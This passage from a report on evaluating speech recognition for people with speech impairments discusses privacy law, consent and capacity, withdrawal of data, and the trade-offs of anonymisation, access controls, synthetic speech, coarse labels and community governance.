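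1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
2. The organisation limits reuse of the data and protects it with strong security, including replacing names with codes.
3. Only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality can see the data, and the organisation documents their access.
4. No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
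6. Its records explain why using the data was strictly necessary.

An evaluator of speech recognition should be able to meet the condition that other data would not suffice. In Muller and colleagues' tests on Mandarin, the same recogniser had a character error rate of 4.72% on synthetic speech and 33.73% on real dysarthric speech, although the real speech came from only seven people.

The ban on access by others is more difficult, because it seems to stop a company from using this exception to give labelled recordings to an outside auditor. The company would need another legal basis, such as explicit consent. The deletion rule also makes repeat testing awkward, because a developer who deletes the recordings after fixing this year's model can't use them to check next year's model for the same fault.

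Article 4a also allows testing without requiring it. For systems that aren't high-risk, it covers only biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. An emergency line's failure to recognise dysarthric speech would probably qualify, but a smart speaker's errors with song titles might not.

Some critics think the wider exception goes too far. The *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, lists sensitive data among the areas where the Omnibus weakens or complicates safeguards. The National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection authorities had asked lawmakers to allow such processing only when strictly necessary and within clear limits.

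A second Digital Omnibus, not yet law, would change the GDPR. The Council of the EU announced the member states' negotiating position in a press release on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reported the next day that the European Parliament still had to agree on its own (*EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

Two of the proposals matter for speech data. The European Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so that data which could identify someone would not always count. This might have let a company treat recordings with coded names as outside the GDPR, but the member states rejected the change. The Commission also proposed an exception for sensitive data in AI development. According to a Council of the EU document, the exception would apply only if an organisation does not aim to process such data and some remains anyway. It would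 therefore not cover deliberately labelling speakers by disability. The privacy campaign group noyb objects to "massive loopholes for AI" in *AI*, its response to the member states' vote.

### Gaps in US law

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 9. The main federal health privacy law, HIPAA, covers health insurers, most healthcare providers and the companies that handle data for them. It generally doesn't cover a technology company that collects recordings directly from volunteers. A stroke diagnosis can therefore have legal protection in a hospital's files and little or none in a start-up's training data. HIPAA's checklist for removing identifying details from health records includes voiceprints, alongside names and addresses.

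Some states fill part of the gap, so protection depends a lot on where the contributor lives. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires private companies to get written permission before collecting a voiceprint and lets people sue those that don't. Texas also restricts the commercial use of voiceprints, but leaves enforcement to its attorney general. These laws are mainly about identification, so they may not cover a company that analyses a voice for signs of illness without trying to identify the speaker. Washington's My Health My Data Act addresses inferred diagnoses more directly, because its definition of health data includes information that an organisation infers with an algorithm.

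### Consent when understanding varies

Capacity is the ability to understand, weigh up and communicate a particular decision. A diagnosis doesn't settle whether someone has it. A man with aphasia may fully understand how researchers will use his voice but be unable to say so or sign his name. A woman with an intellectual disability may easily decide whether to be recorded today, but find it harder to weigh the risk that somebody will misuse the recording in ten years.

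In supported decision-making, other people help the person understand the choice and express it, but the person decides. Support might include an easy-read form with pictures, a trusted friend and a few days to think. The researcher then has to check that the person understood. "Do you agree?" invites an automatic yes, so teach-back, in which the person explains the information in their own words, works better, as it does for medicine instructions. The researcher can ask the person to explain who will hear the recordings, how to stop taking part and what can't be undone afterwards.

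If someone can't make the decision even with support, a guardian or other legal representative may be able to give permission. Researchers should also seek the person's assent, meaning their own agreement in whatever form they can give it. If the person pushes the microphone away, the session should end, even if the guardian has signed a consent form. Senette obtained consent from both the participant and her caregiver. This is sensible, but two signatures don't show who made the decision, so researchers should record how the person expressed their choice.

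With a progressive illness, consenting once at the start isn't enough. A woman with early dementia may understand the study when she joins and have forgotten it six months later. Researchers can ask her again before each session. At the start, they can also ask what she would want if she could no longer decide, and whom they should consult. People with ALS usually keep the ability to decide, though some develop dementia. Losing their speech can make it harder for them to object. Many of the recordings in an ALS collection will still exist after the speakers have died. The GDPR doesn't cover the data of people who have died and leaves it to each country to decide whether to protect it.

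Recordings can also be used in ways the speakers never agreed to. UGAkan, a collection of speech in the West African language Akan, has an open licence, but Muller and colleagues found that its consent form allows only the training of a speech recogniser. A researcher who read only the licence might use the recordings to predict diagnoses. Combining collections adds to the problem. Muller and colleagues have participant-level consent records for only a few of their 61 collections, and they note that ethics approval for an original study doesn't automatically cover merging its data into a larger collection.

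### Withdrawing after a model has learned from the data

Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, but withdrawal doesn't make earlier processing unlawful. An organiser can delete a person's recordings and ask everyone who received copies to do the same. Trained models are harder to deal with. Muller and colleagues report that SAP's agreement classes a model trained on the recordings as a research result, not data, if it contains no more than a trivial portion of them. The recipient can sell the model and keep using it after the agreement ends.

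A contributor who withdraws can stop future training but cannot recall existing models. The surest way to remove one person's influence is to retrain the model without their recordings, and Nguyen and colleagues' system used speech from more than 1,100 people. The developer's rights may be limited if a model has memorised recordings and can reproduce them, because it may then no longer count as a result. Muller and colleagues therefore require a check for this before they release a model.

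Withdrawing from a test set is simpler because no model has learned from the recordings, but it can expose the result of the person who leaves. Suppose an organiser reports an average WER of 20% for 24 stroke survivors, and later 19% for the 23 who remain. Anyone can work out that the person who left had a WER of 43% (24 × 20 − 23 × 19).

A consent form should explain the limits on withdrawal before the person decides. It could read: "You can stop at any time. We will delete your recordings. We cannot take your voice out of computer programs that have already learned from it."

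### Whether to leave people out

Researchers sometimes protect people who may not be able to consent by leaving them out of datasets. The harms this avoids are mostly feared rather than documented. But systems are known to work worst for the people missing from the data, and excluding them makes that harder to fix. The 2025 SAP challenge had too few test speakers with Down syndrome to report a separate result for them.

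Leaving disabled people out of evaluation data doesn't keep their voices private. A bank's voice agent still processes disabled customers' calls and may store them, but the bank doesn't measure how badly the agent serves these customers.

Tang and colleagues criticise treating disabled people as objects of protection who supply data but have little say in how others use it. Muller, who has motor neurone disease and communicates only through an eye-gaze interface, shows that they can have more say. He leads the CANDOR project, including its rules on sharing.

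One reason for caution is that people can't change their voice the way they change a password. People who can't follow an explanation of the risks are also less likely to notice misuse or complain about it, and a company may get most of the benefit. A guardian's signature is not always enough to protect them. Starting in the 1950s, researchers at Willowbrook State School in New York deliberately gave hepatitis to children with intellectual disabilities whose parents had signed consent forms.

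A recording for a speech test carries far less risk, but the case shows why researchers need to justify including people who can't consent for themselves. The justification is strongest when the test set stays on the organiser's server, because the results can directly help people with the same condition and the organiser can still delete the recordings. It is weakest for a public release, because nobody can recall the copies. For someone who can't decide even with support, a guardian's permission and the person's own assent seem sufficient for the private test set but not for the public release.

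## Ways to protect contributors, and what each costs the evaluation

An organiser can reduce the risk to contributors by altering their voices, restricting access to the recordings, processing them on one machine, replacing them with synthetic speech or removing labels. Each measure hides some information, and the evaluator has to work out whether the test needed that information.

### Altering the voice

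Voice anonymisation changes a recording so that it no longer sounds like the person who made it. In *Introducing the VoicePrivacy Initiative* (2020), the organisers of a series of public competitions ask for systems that hide the speaker's identity as much as possible and distort everything else about the speech as little as possible. Each speaker should also keep the same new voice across recordings, so that researchers can still tell people apart. Three methods are common:

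- Formant shifting moves the frequencies that a person's mouth and throat amplify most, known as formants. The software analyses the sound in short slices, shifts the formants by an amount called the McAdams coefficient and rebuilds the audio with the same words and timing.
- Voice conversion replaces each short slice of sound with similar sounds from another speaker.
- Resynthesis transcribes the recording, and a synthetic voice then reads the transcript aloud.

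Shifting the formants in a recording can help hide who is speaking, but it could also hide the impairment, because formants help listeners tell vowels apart and dysarthria often blurs vowels. Tayebi Arasteh, Arias-Vergara and colleagues (2024) tested formant shifting on recordings of 2,742 German speakers, including 355 with dysarthria, in *The Impact of Speech Anonymization on Pathology and Its Limits*. For people with dysarthria, it raised the equal error rate of speaker-matching software from 1.8% to 36.6%, where 50% would mean guessing.

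The signs of dysarthria mostly remained after the voices were altered. Software trained to detect the disorder scored a randomly chosen patient above a randomly chosen healthy speaker 97.3% of the time with the original voices and 94.9% with the altered ones.

The protection is much weaker against an attacker who knows the method. When the researchers trained the matching software on other people's altered voices, its error rate for speakers with dysarthria was 7.1%. A small dataset also leaves the attacker fewer people to rule out. In a collection of 24 people with dysarthria, software that had not been trained on altered voices would wrongly match a target's voice to about eight others, while software that had would wrongly match it to fewer than two. The researchers recommend publishing large collections, which is difficult for rare conditions.

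Listeners easily notice when a recording has been anonymized by shifting its formants. In *Perceptual implications of automatic anonymization in pathological speech*, ten people compared original and formant-shifted recordings of 180 speakers. They identified the altered version 91% of the time and rated its quality at 49 out of 100, compared with 79 for the original.

A clinician who didn't know which recordings were altered gave 26 of 30 people with dysarthria the same severity grade for both versions. However, the clinician graded 14 of the 60 healthy speakers as mildly impaired only in the altered recordings, because leftover noise sounded like hoarseness. Altering both groups' voices could therefore make comparisons between typical and atypical speakers less clear.

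### Whether an altered voice still tests the same thing

Anonymised speech may be harder or easier for a recogniser to transcribe, but a detector or clinician may still recognise a disorder in it. *Evaluating Parkinson's Disease Detection in Anonymized Speech* (Franzreb, Teixeira and colleagues, 2026) measured how anonymisation affected both transcription and detection in Spanish speakers with and without Parkinson's disease. The table shows the results for sentences read by Colombian speakers. The F1 score combines the share of patients the detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct. For the anonymised recordings, the researchers retrained the detector on anonymised speech.

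| Recording | Error in matching speakers with Parkinson's | Parkinson's detector (F1) | Whisper's WER, all speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.2% | 79 | 13% |
| Voice conversion | 21.2% | 76 | 21% |
| Resynthesis from a transcript | 38.4% | 53 | 12% |

Voice conversion preserved enough signs of the disorder for the detector to find it, but made transcription harder. On a second set of recordings, from Spain, conversion roughly doubled Whisper's word error rate, from 8% to 17%. An evaluator who published only the converted recordings would blame the recogniser or the speakers for errors that the conversion caused.

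Resynthesis gave the best privacy, but its 12% error rate does not show that transcription was unharmed. Whisper transcribed the original speech, a clear synthetic voice read the transcript, and Whisper transcribed that reading, so the 12% mostly repeats the errors of the first transcription. Any other recogniser tested on this audio would inherit those errors and face none of the difficulty of the original speech. The detector's score of 53 also suggests that little of the disorder was still audible.

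Resynthesis is even less suitable for testing how systems handle stuttering. Franzreb and colleagues cite a study in which it removed the stuttering. Voice conversion keeps the speaker's timing, so *Impact of pathological speech on speaker anonymization* (Hintz, Bayerl and colleagues, 2023) proposed it for uses that need to preserve the speech pattern, such as self-help training. Little other evidence exists, as only two of the 228 papers on stuttered speech that Toyin and colleagues reviewed examined anonymisation or privacy.

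The right method therefore depends on what is being tested. Franzreb and colleagues found that voice conversion preserved the length of pauses very well but lost vocal tremor and most of the detail of articulation. Converted recordings could be good enough to test whether a voice agent interrupts people who pause, but they would be a poor test of how well a recogniser handles slurred consonants.

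Altered speech may be more useful for training recognisers than for testing them. Hofstetter and Baumann (2026), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning*, applied formant shifting to about 132 hours of speech from 425 people with aphasia. A recogniser trained on the altered recordings performed 18% better than a generic model did on unaltered speech.

They also report that the alteration raised the matching software's error rate by 440%. This figure probably overstates the protection, because none of their simulated attackers trained on altered voices. Altering the voice also does not change what the speaker says. One of the paper's sample transcripts mentions a speaker's move to California with a family member, which could be enough for an acquaintance to recognise the person.

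It is unknown whether recognisers would rank in the same order on original and altered recordings of atypical speech. Franzreb and colleagues measured transcription only with Whisper, and Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues didn't measure it. An organiser could find out by running the same recognisers on both versions on a private server and publishing the difference in error rates for each condition. If the ranking holds, releasing the altered recordings would let outsiders compare recognisers usefully, though the error rates could still be wrong.

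### Controlling who gets the recordings

Access controls leave the recordings as they are and limit who can use them. A data use agreement is a contract that sets out what recipients may do with them. It can't stop someone from copying a file, but it identifies who is responsible for misuse.

According to Zheng and colleagues, about 40 parties signed the agreement for the 2025 SAP challenge. Only the 100 test speakers, less than a fifth of the 524 contributors, had the strongest protection. Their recordings stayed on a private server at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications, where the submitted models were tested.

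Keeping the test recordings on a private server prevents outsiders from downloading them and makes it harder to tune a system to them. It also prevents outsiders from listening to the recordings a system got wrong, correcting a reference transcript or calculating how much a score depends on a few speakers. The organiser can make up for much of this by publishing results by condition, a range for each result and separate figures for the hardest speakers. Researchers could also propose further analyses for the organiser to run.

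Commercial recognisers offered only online are difficult to test on a private server. The company would have to hand over its model, or the organiser would have to send the company the recordings, which defeats the purpose of the server. The leading 2025 teams all built on recognisers whose models are public. Organisers could therefore learn little from private-server tests about the products that disabled people use, unless companies agree to process the recordings without keeping them.

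Password-protected archives allow more scrutiny of an evaluation but protect contributors less. AphasiaBank and its sister archive DementiaBank give access to researchers and clinicians who apply and agree to rules on use. Many teams can use the same recordings, so they can investigate why Whisper's error rate on aphasic speech was 14% in one study and 62% in another. But every download creates another copy, and the recordings may end up in a system's training data. An archive also needs rules on whether members may upload recordings to a commercial service.

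Companies can keep their collections private. Google's Project Euphonia, which began in 2019, had gathered more than a million recordings from over 1,000 people with impaired speech by 2021. Google has used them to improve its own recognisers but hasn't opened the collection to researchers in general. Fewer organisations hold copies, so deleting a person's recordings should be simpler. But outsiders have to trust Google's figures, because they can't check the transcripts, the mix of conditions, or whether test speakers also appear in the training data.

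Companies can support a test they don't control alone, as they have with SAP. Employees of Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft co-wrote its 2025 challenge paper with university researchers. A company with its own collection could let outside researchers submit models to its server, or let an independent auditor inspect the data on site.

### Processing recordings on one machine

A recogniser that runs on a researcher's laptop or a user's phone doesn't need to send the recording to anyone. Cohn and colleagues used two laptop-sized models for this reason, and the larger one narrowed the gap for speakers with dementia. A privacy rule that limits model size can therefore make an evaluation understate how well speech technology could work for disabled people.

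A small model doesn't always perform much worse than a large one, since the small Qwen3-ASR beat much larger systems on SAP recordings. An evaluator could measure the difference by running a small and a large model on recordings that contributors have agreed to share, and could report it separately for the speakers whose speech is hardest to recognize.

Local processing can also protect the private conversations stored on communication devices. Users could rate the accuracy of their past messages on the device, which could then send the evaluator only the totals. The evaluator would learn how often predictions changed the meaning without reading any messages, but couldn't check the ratings or find out what went wrong.

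Franzreb and colleagues mention two related approaches. Software on the user's device can extract only the measurements needed for a particular purpose, but no one can later recover the rest of the speech to study something else. Cryptographic methods can process a recording while keeping it confidential, but they need much more computing power and a complicated setup.

### Replacing people with synthetic speech

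A synthetic voice can read thousands of test sentences without tiring contributors or recording their private lives. *AphaVoice* shows the appeal and limits of this approach. It trained a speech generator on AphasiaBank recordings of one man and one woman so that medical students could practise with simulated patients. A severity setting controls how often the software adds pauses, repeated sounds and fillers such as "um". In the paper's own tests, silence made up 49% of the male voice's speech and 55% of the female voice's, close to published figures for real aphasic speech.

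The developers also treated a recogniser's errors as evidence of realism, aiming for a WER close to the 38% average that earlier research had found on aphasic speech. Whisper's WER was 36.5% on the male voice and 29% on the female one. The developers had not yet collected ratings from clinicians.

Testing recognisers on a voice made this way would be circular. Suppose a developer adjusts a synthetic voice until Whisper gets 38% of the words wrong. Testing Whisper on that voice would only reproduce the 38%. If a rival recogniser gets 25% wrong, it may be better at understanding people with aphasia, or just better at handling the oddities of this voice. Noise or garbled sounds could also produce a 38% error rate without resembling aphasia.

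*AphaVoice* partly addresses this concern by counting the types of error. Missing words made up 43–49% of Whisper's errors, and the paper attributes these to dropped fillers and incomplete grammar. But Whisper often leaves out "um" when the speaker is fluent too, so this isn't strong evidence of realistic aphasia. The voice also reads from a script, and a language model wrote half of the 50 test scripts. The mistakes that matter most in aphasia, such as saying "chair" for "lamp", would appear only if the scriptwriter included them.

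A synthetic voice doesn't necessarily protect the person it imitates. *AphaVoice* copies two real speakers, and its developers checked that each voice kept a consistent identity. The more a synthetic voice sounds like the original speaker, the more easily someone could identify that speaker from it.

Synthetic speech is most useful when the evaluator needs to control one thing exactly. For example, a test could insert pauses of one, two and four seconds into the same request to find how long a speaker can pause before a voice agent interrupts. Synthetic speech is much less reliable for estimating how many errors real users will face, since Muller and colleagues' recogniser made far more errors on real dysarthric speech than on synthetic speech. A developer who wants to rely on a synthetic test should first check that it ranks recognisers in the same order as a test on recordings of people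 who didn't contribute to the synthetic voice.

Researchers may also be using synthetic speech when people would be willing to record themselves. Toyin and colleagues found that 28% of the papers on stuttered-speech data used large synthetic datasets, while survey respondents who stutter were highly willing to donate recordings. The respondents took part unpaid and mostly heard about the survey through speech-language pathologists, so they were probably more willing to donate than average.

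### Recording fewer or coarser labels

Organisers can replace diagnoses with functional descriptions, which record how a person communicates instead of why. For someone testing a voice agent, "often pauses for more than two seconds in a sentence" is more informative than "stroke", since some people who have had a stroke speak fluently. Tang and colleagues argue in *Cripping AI* for moving away from rigid diagnostic categories and towards people's needs and experiences.

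Contributors should usually help write their own descriptions. *Cripping AI* notes that people who stutter can sound fluent by replacing every word they expect to block on. A listener might label them "fluent", although they may be unable to say a fixed command, where they can't substitute words.

Recording functional descriptions instead of diagnoses has drawbacks too. An organisation for people with cerebral palsy would have no figure for that group to take to a developer. The descriptions still reveal that a contributor has a disability, and a detailed one may fit only one person in a dataset.

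Evaluators can also merge small groups or leave out their results, but merging can hide serious failures. If a system failed six of the 24 stroke survivors in the 2026 SAP challenge's hidden test sets and nobody else, the overall failure rate among the 193 speakers would be 3.1%.

Publishing a separate result for a small group has the opposite problem, because the result is imprecise. Suppose a system works for all 24 stroke survivors. If the speakers were a random sample and the true failure rate among stroke survivors were *p*, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − *p*)²⁴, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 12%. A perfect result for 24 people is therefore compatible with a system that fails nearly one stroke survivor in eight.

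The table shows the same calculation for other group sizes. The eight-person group comes from dividing the 24 evenly into three levels of severity.

| People tested, with no failures | Highest true failure rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 13 (Parkinson's disease, 2026 test sets) | 21% |
| 24 (stroke) | 12% |
| 58 (cerebral palsy) | 5% |
| 193 (everyone) | 1.5% |

Coarser labels produce larger groups and tighter limits, but each limit applies only to the average of the merged group. The 1.5% limit for everyone combined does not apply to stroke survivors alone, whose limit is still 12%.

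A reasonable compromise is to keep detailed labels on the private server and publish results only for groups above a minimum size, along with the number of people and the range of results. For smaller groups, the organiser could tell developers privately that a system is failing. The better solution is to recruit more people, which makes results more precise and makes it less likely that a combination of details fits only one person. To rule out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence, an evaluator would need to test 299 people and find no failures.

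### Giving contributors a say

Community governance means people from the group being recorded help decide what to collect, how to label it and who may use it. AImpower.org, a US non-profit that works with people who stutter, has used this approach for its speech datasets. Tang and colleagues explain in *Cripping AI* that members of the community or their allies conducted the interviews. The datasets include unscripted conversations and voice commands because people who stutter often use speech technology in those situations.

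Involving people who stutter in collecting the data can improve the measurement as well as the treatment of contributors. Many stuttering datasets contain passages read aloud in front of researchers, and people may feel less comfortable stuttering openly in front of somebody who has never stuttered. A recogniser could therefore perform better on those recordings than in everyday use. People who stutter can also correct the labels used for scoring, as two researchers who stutter did when they relabelled a collection of podcast clips.

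However, involvement takes effort and can be distressing. *Cripping AI* warns that listening to and labelling one's own stuttering can provoke strong emotions. If labels change as the community's understanding develops, scores from different years may not be comparable unless the organiser keeps each version and rescores older systems. Community interviewers may know the contributors, which can put contributors at ease but also lets the interviewers recognise their voices and learn private details.

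How contributors are paid can affect who ends up in the dataset. If an organiser pays per sentence, someone who speaks at half the usual speed earns half as much per hour, and people who tire quickly have less reason to continue. The speakers with the highest recognition error rates could then supply the least data. Paying for time, including breaks, and paying people who stop early would reduce this bias. Organisers should also tell contributors that payments might affect their disability benefits.

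Contributors could have a say in later uses of their data by choosing in advance which ones they accept, or by electing a committee to decide on each request. A committee could delay useful research, and its members might not represent people with other needs or opinions. Tang and colleagues say that AImpower.org is still developing arrangements for community members to oversee its data.

A committee could also affect which results reach the public. If it refused access to a company whose product works badly, nobody would measure the failure. If it favoured partners who fund the dataset, critics might struggle to check those partners' claims. Publishing each request with the decision and the reason would let outsiders notice such patterns without seeing any recordings.
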